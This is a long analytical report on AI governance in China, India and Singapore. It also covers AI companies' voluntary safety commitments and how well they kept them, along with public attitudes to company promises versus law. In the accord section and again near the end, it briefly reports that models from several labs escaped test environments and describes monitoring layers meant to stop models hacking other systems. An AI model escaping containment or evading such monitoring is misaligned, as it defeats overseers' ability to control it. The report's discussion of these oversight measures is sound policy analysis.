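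The CAC, which is both a Communist Party office and a government agency, made the decisions. Voters had no say, but public anger had some influence. In September 2020, a magazine investigation into delivery apps spread across Chinese social media. It described how the apps' algorithms set deadlines so tight that riders broke traffic laws to meet them. The 2022 rules require companies that manage workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay, hours and rest. The rule on prices also came after complaints about apps that charged loyal customers more.

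Control of information explains more of the timing. In 2017, three years before the report on delivery riders, Party newspapers attacked the news app Toutiao for letting algorithms choose people's news. In 2018, regulators made its owner, ByteDance, close a popular app for sharing jokes. Economic policy then limited how strict the rules became. The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and academics objected, the final version required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted models that they don't offer to the public.

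### Whether Chinese trust rests on companies or the state

Chinese people who say they trust companies that use AI with their data may mean that the companies are decent or that the state would punish them if they weren't. The state has publicly punished some companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi, which the CAC fined about $1.2 billion in 2022 for breaking data laws. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 49% of Chinese respondents knew of a law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, the highest share of the 47 countries. This fits Knowles and Richards's argument that visible enforcement builds trust.

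In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for government rules over company rules was strongest in China, though respondents' caution may explain part of that. The result also suggests that trust in companies there depends on supervision, because people who trusted companies without it would have less reason to care who wrote the rules.

However, Edelman found that 73% of people in China trust foreign companies, which the Chinese state doesn't back in the same way. This isn't decisive, because foreign companies that sell in China also answer to Chinese regulators. Some of the trust probably depends on the state, but no survey has measured how much. A survey could test this by describing the same company to two random groups of respondents and telling only one group that a regulator inspects it.

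### India

India's government has changed its mind about AI law more than once. In April 2023, it told parliament that it wasn't considering one. In March 2024, the IT ministry told companies to get permission before releasing "under-tested" or unreliable models in India. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

The ministry then turned to guidelines, which it published on 5 November 2025. Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), the official announcement, lists the members of the committee that drafted them. A computer scientist at IIT Madras chaired it, and the members included civil servants, a Microsoft researcher, a partner in a law firm and a co-founder of a software think tank. Nobody on the list came from a consumer or civil liberties group. The public could comment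 on a draft, and a second committee reviewed the comments. The final text differed greatly from that draft, according to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

The government's main stated reason was to encourage innovation. The top civil servant at the ministry stressed that the ministry had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation (the law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025)). In December 2025, a minister told parliament that a new law covering all sectors was "not required at this stage" because existing laws and sector regulators were sufficient (Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025)).

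The guidelines couldn't do everything that statement promised. The minister said they didn't allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI, but also that they created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. Anyone harmed by such a system would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. One law the minister named was the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, but most of the duties it places on companies hadn't yet taken effect.

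The committee planned to look for gaps in the law in the short term, amend existing laws in the medium term and adopt new ones for emerging risks in the long term, according to a newspaper report on the digital newsstand Magzter.

Binding rules arrived within months, but only for fake content. Since 20 February 2026, India has required platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and large social media companies must ask users whether their posts are AI-generated and check the answers. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36. The rules were slow to come for such a prominent issue, as the minister had promised action in November 2023, after a fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry.

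### Indian opinion and the turn towards a law

India was the only country in the Melbourne and KPMG study where fewer than half of respondents (48%) said AI regulation was needed. The next-lowest figure was 57%. Ministers had ruled out a law in 2023, well before the survey, and their stated reasons were about innovation and existing law. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the government chose guidelines because people didn't want a law.

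The 48% is also a poor guide to what Indians want. Gillespie and colleagues found that 87% of the same respondents wanted laws and action against AI misinformation. Stanford HAI notes that in Ipsos's survey for Google, India was one of the few countries where more people chose protecting industries through regulation than chose advancing science and medicine. Many Indians seem to want protection from particular harms but to be unenthusiastic about "regulation" in the abstract, which may remind them of permits and paperwork. The government's record up to early 2026 happened to match these preferences fairly well.

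In October 2026, the government changed course. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, but insisted that industry take primary responsibility for the risks (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). Two weeks later, he said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and that legislation was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he gave no draft obligations and didn't explain what had prompted the change.

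Public worry may have contributed. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points, the sharpest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed. The timing weakens this explanation, though, because the government declined to legislate after that rise and changed its mind about a year later.

News about the technology itself is a better explanation. The consultation paper still hadn't appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid international alarm about AI and encryption (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). Diplomacy may explain the earlier guidelines. Sinha, in *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing*, argued that they achieved little beyond giving India a framework to show at the AI summit it hosted in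 February 2026. Neither explanation depends on public demand.

### Singapore

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and has since added versions for generative AI (2024) and AI agents (2026). All three are voluntary and advise companies on matters such as when a human should review a decision and what to tell customers.

The government also built AI Verify, a free toolkit launched in 2022 that companies run on their own systems. The software tests whether a model treats groups differently, whether small changes to the input disrupt its results and whether its decisions can be explained. The company also answers a checklist about its procedures, and receives a report it can show to customers. There is no pass mark, and a company can keep a bad report private. In a 2025 pilot, officials matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with outside testers.

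Sector regulators impose most of the constraints on how companies use AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, issued principles on fairness and accountability in AI in 2018, and in 2024 it reviewed how banks managed the risks of AI. The principles aren't law, but few banks would ignore the authority that licenses them. Medical AI needs approval from the health regulator, and the privacy law applies to personal data whether or not a company uses AI.

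Parliament has also passed narrow laws on prominent harms. In October 2024, it banned realistic fake videos and recordings of candidates during elections. Platforms that disobey an order to remove them can be fined up to S$1 million. In November 2025, it passed a law setting up a commission to help victims of online abuse, including fake sexual images.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both promotes and regulates the digital industry, made the main decisions. In 2023, one of its directors told CNBC that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI yet and wanted to learn first how companies used it. Public demand had little to do with this choice. One party has governed since 1959 and could pass an AI act in weeks.

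Singapore's economy offers a simpler explanation than trust. The country has about six million people and depends on foreign companies, which could skip such a small market if its rules were costly. Unlike the EU, Singapore mostly can't make a company in California change its product, but it can offer the company a cheap way to prove to buyers elsewhere that its product works.

High trust could still have made this approach easier to sustain. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 52% of Singaporeans thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate, the joint highest share among the advanced economies, with Latvia. Yet only 24% knew of any AI law or policy in their country, so many of the satisfied respondents can't have been judging the frameworks and were presumably judging the government instead.

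### Different rules and similar satisfaction

| | China | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach by late 2026 | Approval before public release | Guidelines, with a law under discussion | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools |
| Binding rule on fake content | Labels on AI-generated content | Labels and fast removal | Ban on fakes of election candidates |
| Think current rules are adequate (%) | 69 | 73 | 52 |
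| Know of an AI law or policy (%) | 49 | 41 | 24 |

The last two rows come from a survey that KPMG and the University of Melbourne ran in late 2024 and early 2025, before India's labelling rules and China's latest ones.

Trust in AI companies is high in China, India and Singapore, but China has strict rules, India has guidelines and Singapore has voluntary frameworks, so high trust doesn't predict how strict a country's approach will be. All three, however, have binding rules on fake content, as do several countries where people distrust AI companies. This suggests that a visible harm can lead to a narrow law at almost any level of trust.

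People's satisfaction with AI regulation also has little connection with the rules they live under. Indians and Chinese were about equally likely to find the rules adequate, though only China required approval for chatbots. India was one of only four countries in the survey where a majority thought there was already *too much* AI regulation, and China, which had far more, was not among them.

### Whether trust gives governments a free hand

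Public trust may give a government more freedom in regulating AI without determining which rules it chooses. People who trust their government to handle AI would accept either a strict law or guidelines, and the government's own aims would decide which it adopts. China's government wanted to control information, India's wanted to promote innovation, and Singapore's wanted to attract business.

The similar satisfaction in China and India fits this argument. If trusting people want whatever their government thinks is right, the unmet demand in the thermostat model stays near zero under any policy, and nothing pushes the government to regulate more or less.

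But the three cases could not have contradicted this argument, because strict law, mild law and no law all count as discretion. Governments in distrustful countries have also made very different choices, from the EU's AI Act to Australia's decision to drop its guardrails. If distrust limited what governments could do, we would expect their choices to be more similar.

The freedom may also come from the political system. China's leaders don't face competitive elections and Singapore's have never lost one, so both could probably ignore public opinion on AI even if trust collapsed. Of the three, India supports the argument best because its government can lose office. Voters didn't constrain it on AI, but start-ups got the permission rule withdrawn in two weeks. Trust also has limits once an issue affects people's livelihoods. A year of farmers' protests forced the government to repeal three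 farm laws in 2021.

A survey experiment could test the argument directly. Researchers would tell a random half of respondents that their government planned a strict AI law, and the other half that it planned to rely on guidelines, then ask whether they approved. These made-up results would support it:

| Trust in government to regulate AI | Approve of a strict law (%) | Approve of guidelines (%) | Difference (points) |
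|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Low | 55 | 25 | 30 |

Trust gives a government more freedom to choose between policies if trusting people's approval depends less on which policy they hear about than other people's does. High approval among trusting people wouldn't be enough to show this, because they may approve of most things the government does. If the difference in approval between policies were 30 points in both rows, trust would make a government more popular without giving it more freedom.

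India could provide a test outside the laboratory, because its government has now argued for both positions. If Indians who trust the government take their views from it, the share of Indians who say AI needs regulation should have risen after October 2026, with the largest rise among those who trust the government. A rise that began earlier, or was just as large among people who distrust the government, would suggest that people were reacting to AI itself. Pew or the Melbourne researchers could check this by repeating their questions.

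Comparing countries would require more cases and a proper measure of how strict their AI laws are. If the argument is right, the duties and penalties that companies face should vary more among countries with high regulatory trust than among those with low trust, even when their political systems are similar. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025 and would be a useful case to add, but neither Pew's 2025 survey nor the Melbourne and KPMG study included it.

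## What AI companies have promised and how far they have kept it

Since 2023, AI companies have made voluntary commitments to governments in North America, Europe and Asia. The most detailed study of these commitments found public evidence that 16 companies had kept about half of what they promised the White House. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Several leading labs have since weakened their own promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Companies that made the same promises to the same governments have such different records that whether a promise is kept seems to depend more on the company than on the government.

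| Commitments | Made to | Who signed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | US government | 16 companies by July 2024 | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at first | None |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | China's AI industry alliance | 17 Chinese companies | Left to self-regulation |
| General-purpose AI code of practice, July 2025 | European Commission | 21 companies in full, xAI in part | European Commission, under the AI Act |
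| White House accord, September 2026 | US government | 6 companies | An auditor that each company hires |

### From Washington to Seoul and Beijing

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to:

- "red-team" their models, which means having testers try to make them do harm
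- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises were to last until laws covered the same issues, and the White House gave nobody the job of checking them.

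The second large set of promises came from a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Its signatories were more international. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, two organisations from the Middle East and China's Zhipu alongside the American firms. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and setting its own threshold for how much risk would be too much. Total Telecom reported that each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't reduce the risks enough.

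Four AI developers agreed around the time of a summit in November 2023 to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first Seoul signatories, although the organisers had approached others, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar commitments at home. Their industry alliance belongs to a state-backed research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their systems (AGORA's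 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that these promises closely match the Seoul ones. Companies in China must also pass the state's own tests before they can offer a chatbot to the public, even if they break their promises about testing.

### Why the EU code is different

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet binding duties in the AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also manage the "systemic" risks that come with such capable models. Independent experts wrote the code, which was published in July 2025 and has one chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

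A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. They could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to find its own way to show that it meets them. The code is therefore closer to co-regulation than to a voluntary commitment like the one made at Seoul.

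Meta refused to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

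Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments, and later the 2026 accord, but not the one document that a regulator could hold it to. It may have declined because it objected to particular rules, as Kaplan said. Its choices also suggest that companies find it easier to sign promises that carry no legal consequences.

### New promises in 2026

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Indian developers promised to help governments understand how people use AI, including its effects on jobs, and to test models in more languages and cultural settings (Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*). These were the host government's priorities and had little to do with catastrophic risk. Keeping these promises would burden a lab much less than holding back a model.

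In the United States, President Trump has opposed new AI safety laws but has asked companies for promises. A June 2026 order invited labs to give security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). That same month, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

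Trump and the heads of six companies signed a broader accord on 29 September, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had got out of test environments. Google, Nvidia and xAI also signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
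2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The administration announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

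The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they must put minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. These deadlines make it easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated steps requires a company to publish the findings.

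Also in December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles that came out of a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. The companies promised AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control, but it is unclear whether the principles are binding (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

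### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. For example, the promise on model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

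A company scored one point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. It scored zero if they didn't, or if the researchers found no such documents. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53% and the median was 50%. OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%) scored highest, but no company met all 30 indicators.

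| Commitment | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92 |
| Report publicly on models | 64 |
| Research risks to society | 55 |
| Share information about risks | 53 |
| Red-team models | 35 |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34 |
| Protect model weights | 23 |

Wang and colleagues give the score for model weights as 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results, because they score one company, Palantir, at zero in one place and 100% in another. Model weights have the lowest score whichever figure is used.

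The highest score is misleading because half of the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images, and most of that half got full credit for marking such content when they had none to mark. Excluding that commitment lowers the average to about 47% across the other seven commitments.

A low score doesn't always mean that a company broke its promises. The White House asked much the same of every company, including some that mostly don't build models and so have few model weights to protect. This may partly explain why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

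Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. No company scored for helping citizens understand the technology, although that promise would have been easy to keep.

### A broader index

The newest independent ratings are harsher. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts graded each company in each area, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI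 under control.

OpenAI got 83% in one study and a C in the other because the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had shown that it did what it promised, while the institute's experts judged whether what it did was good enough. A company that keeps a modest promise therefore scores well with Wang and colleagues but gets a poor grade from the institute.

The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and it grades companies partly on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised, and on whether they answered its survey. The grades therefore measure agreement with the institute to some extent, although the four companies that appear in both studies rank in nearly the same order in each.

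### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, and it committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. This was among the most demanding promises any lab had made at the time, because keeping it could mean falling behind competitors.

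Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause even if competitors did not. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It replaced the old promise with commitments to report regularly on risk and publish a plan for improving its safeguards.

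The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were not persuaded and asked Anthropic to reverse the change. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative. Anthropic's new policy isn't weaker in every way, however, as the institute credits the company with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to outside audits.

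Anthropic's argument has some merit, since one lab's pause wouldn't stop the others. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause means little unless the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. If the argument is right, it is also a reason for binding law, because when no company will stop alone, only a rule that applies to all of them can make any of them stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause only if their rivals, including those in China, stopped at the same time and could prove it.

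The change also shows a weakness in the Seoul commitments. Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds, but it sets those thresholds itself. A company can therefore revise its framework without breaking its promise to follow it.

### What the scores cannot show

Both sets of scores rely heavily on what companies disclose. Suppose one lab guards its model weights well and publishes nothing about it, while another publishes an excellent security policy and ignores it. Under the method used by Wang and colleagues, the first lab would get no points for security and the second would get full marks. Wang and colleagues point out that secrecy can be reasonable, because describing security measures in detail may help thieves. The companies also hadn't promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting.

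The method also misses cases where a company keeps a promise in one place and undermines it in another. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues knew this but chose to credit any constructive step, because the White House had never said what protecting children would require.

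Vague promises are easy to keep because nearly any company can say it is "advancing privacy". A promise to give a named institute access to every new model 30 days before release would be much easier to break, so a company that made it might score worse than one that promised less. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would prove that a company had met it, and that they require companies to report publicly.

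The scores also don't show what the promises changed. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but companies advertise their models' abilities anyway. To measure a promise's effect, researchers would need to compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, or compare signatories' behaviour before and after signing. People deciding whether to trust these companies can use the scores to see which ones explain what they do, but will learn much less about which ones are safe.

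### Whether it matters which government received the promise

Wang and colleagues scored only promises to the White House, and the Future of Life Institute graded companies' general practice, so neither study compares governments directly. The institute's grades can still serve as a rough test because the nine companies signed different commitments.

| Company | Score (0 to 4.3) | Signed at Seoul | Signed the EU code |
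|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes, as Zhipu | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic and Mistral made the same promises at Seoul and in Brussels, yet Anthropic has the highest score and Mistral the lowest. Scores on the White House commitments also vary widely, from 13% to 83%, even though the companies made them to the same government. These differences between companies are so large that any effect of which government received the promises would be hard to detect.

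Companies have a mixed record even on the central Seoul promise, which was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The institute found in mid-2026 that Z.ai had published none and that Mistral still needed to publish a full one. xAI issued a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

The three Chinese companies score poorly, but their scores are weak evidence about promises made in China, because the institute rewards companies for going beyond what the law requires. It also criticises Chinese developers for leaving safety to the government. A company that passes strict state tests but publishes no framework of its own would score badly on this index.

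There is better evidence that law influences companies. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, but the AI Act still applied to it. This evidence rests only on timing, and the companies may also have been responding to more capable models. The next few years should provide a better test, because the Commission can now enforce the same duties against Meta and the companies that signed. If Meta's safety practices keep up with theirs, the law probably has more influence than signing the code.

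## Whether publics accept company promises in place of law

Most people who want AI companies to regulate themselves want public authorities to regulate them too. Trust in the companies weakens the preference for government rules, but in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment even people with high trust slightly preferred government rules to company ones. Promises may still weaken public support for strict laws. In experiments on environmental policy, that support fell when a whole industry promised to do better, even if it didn't promise much.

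### Support for several kinds of regulation

In the Melbourne and KPMG study, Gillespie and colleagues asked who should regulate AI and offered five answers. People rated each answer separately, so they could agree with all five.

| Who should regulate AI | Disagree (%) | Neutral (%) | Agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 9 | 15 | 76 |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 12 | 17 | 71 |
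| Government or existing regulators | 14 | 17 | 69 |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 18 | 17 | 65 |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 15 | 21 | 64 |

At least 34% of respondents must have wanted both government and industry to regulate AI, because the 69% who wanted government regulation and the 65% who wanted industry regulation add up to 34 points more than 100%. Only 9% disagreed with international law, so at most 9% can have wanted industry regulation while opposing it. The 65% therefore doesn't mean that most people would leave AI to industry.

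"Regulation by industry" is also vague, since it could mean either a lab's own promises or technical standards that companies write and are legally required to follow.

The study's questions about what would make people trust AI have the same limitation, since respondents did not have to choose between measures. Of those surveyed, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its use, and the same share said so if organisations trained their staff to use it responsibly. These equal figures do not show that training could replace a law. An independent third party vouching for the system came last, at a modest 74%, though the September 2026 White House accord relies on this kind of check.

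### Polls with a narrower choice

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. The United States had no general national AI law, and its newest federal policy was a voluntary accord, so people who wanted more regulation were close to saying that promises aren't enough. Some respondents may not have heard of the accord, though.

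Americans are less clear about who should be in charge. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) reported strong support for a federal agency and for a government-designed test of AI developers. But Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry. These results are compatible if people want an agency to have legal powers and independent experts to do the checking. A large majority also wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

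Promises are also poorly suited to slowing AI development, which many people want. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll in which half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A lab can promise to test its models regardless of what its rivals do, but the leading labs have said they would pause only if the others did too.

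A January 2025 YouGov poll in Britain found that 87% of adults would support a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned the poll and had an interest in these results. The poll also didn't offer a voluntary scheme as an alternative to the law.

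In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between government rules and self-regulation by technology firms. Britons, Americans and Chinese people preferred government rules, while Indians had no clear preference. Trust in AI companies is high in both China and India, so high trust doesn't reliably make people content with company rules.

### Who is most open to promises

In the Melbourne and KPMG study, people with more confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI were more likely to believe that current AI rules are adequate, with a correlation of 0.51. In a country with few AI laws, such as India, being satisfied with the current rules largely means being satisfied with what companies do voluntarily, beyond the requirements of older laws.

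But this is only indirect evidence that trust leads people to accept companies' promises. The confidence measure covers universities, hospitals and governments as well as companies. People in China are about as satisfied as people in India, even though China's rules are much stricter.

People in emerging economies are probably more open to company promises, since 38% of respondents there thought there was already too much AI regulation, compared with 20% in advanced economies. But 32% of respondents in emerging economies disagreed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know.

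Lundgren and Tallberg compared "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. The elite group more strongly preferred government to company authority, even though it cared less about putting safety ahead of innovation. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a company promise that reassures the general public could be less convincing to the people with the most influence over policy.

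### When promises reduce demand for law

A company's promise can weaken support for a law by making the law seem less urgent, even if no one considers the promise a full substitute. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this for environmental policy in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, with separate experiments on voters, activists and government officials.

They first asked people how much they supported a strict measure, such as banning plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then described a voluntary step companies might take, and asked about the strict measure again. A "deep" promise might be to make containers from 70% recycled material, and a "shallow" one to use 30%. In some versions every company in the industry took part, and in others only half did.

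Fairly modest promises made all three groups less likely to want strict regulation. Malhotra (2019) gives the size of the effect in simulations of how often the side that wants regulation would prevail:

| What companies do | Supporters of regulation prevail (% of simulated cases) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 |
| Every company makes a shallow promise | 16 |
| Every company makes a deep promise | 4 |

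The shallow promise had about four-fifths of the effect of the deep one when every company joined. The number of companies that joined mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra concludes that "greenwashing", or making a business look greener than it is, may work if the whole industry does it, and suggests that this makes outside audits more important.

The fall from 68% to 16% could have happened without half of the respondents changing their minds. If 55% of people support a ban and a promise persuades a tenth of the population to stop supporting it, support falls to 45%. The ban's supporters would then go from usually winning to usually losing, although nine people in ten hadn't changed their minds.

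A shallow promise is attractive to companies when their whole industry makes it. *Greenwashing and Public Demand for Government Regulation* explains that such a promise protects the industry from political pressure without putting any member at a disadvantage. The protection might not last if critics showed that the promise was empty.

In principle, promises could also have the opposite effect. A company that already meets a standard has shown it can be done, which makes it harder for others to call a law unrealistic. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that scholars have generally not asked whether companies' voluntary action changes what voters want, and names Malhotra and colleagues as a notable exception.

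A promise that companies keep may achieve the same result as a law at lower cost, so weaker public demand for law isn't always a loss. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for packaging, because a lab may release several new models while a legislature waits to see whether the lab's promises work.

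Nobody seems to have repeated Malhotra and colleagues' experiment with AI. Most people can picture a container made of recycled plastic, but few know what good testing of an AI model involves. They might therefore judge an AI promise mainly by how many companies signed it. But people who strongly distrust AI companies might ignore their promises.

The White House accord doesn't seem to have satisfied Americans. The share who wanted more regulation was six points higher in Navigator Research's October 2026 report than in December 2025. Support might have risen further without the accord, which was only a few weeks old at the time and followed news that AI models had escaped from test environments.

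An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would tell one random group about an accord signed by six companies, a second group about one signed by every large lab, and a third group nothing. They would then ask everyone whether they support a duty to report safety incidents and whether they support a ban on training certain models. Trust in AI companies seems to matter more to support for severe restrictions than to support for regulation in general, so a promise might weaken support for the ban but barely change support for the reporting duty.

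### Promises made to other countries' governments

Frontier labs have made most of their promises to a few governments, mainly in the United States, Britain, South Korea and the EU, but people everywhere use the models and bear the risks. A user in São Paulo can't vote for the president who received a promise in Washington, and has no obvious place to complain if the company breaks it.

The argument that company promises lack standing abroad is about authority. When a lab sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, it decides how much danger Brazilians face as well as Americans. The US government can at least claim to represent Americans when it accepts that threshold, but nobody in the arrangement represents Brazilians. This lack of representation would remain a problem even if Brazilians trusted the lab completely.

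Distrust makes the problem more pressing. Edelman found that people trust foreign companies less than domestic ones, by 31 points in Canada. But in Nigeria, far more people trust the United States than their own country to regulate AI, so Nigerians may give some weight to a promise made in Washington.

The main reply is that a company's safety measures protect people in other countries too. If a lab stops thieves from copying a model that could help them attack hospitals, it necessarily protects hospitals in Canada as much as those in Ohio. A company can also change its product everywhere at once, while a treaty may take years. Many governments also have few people who can test an advanced model.

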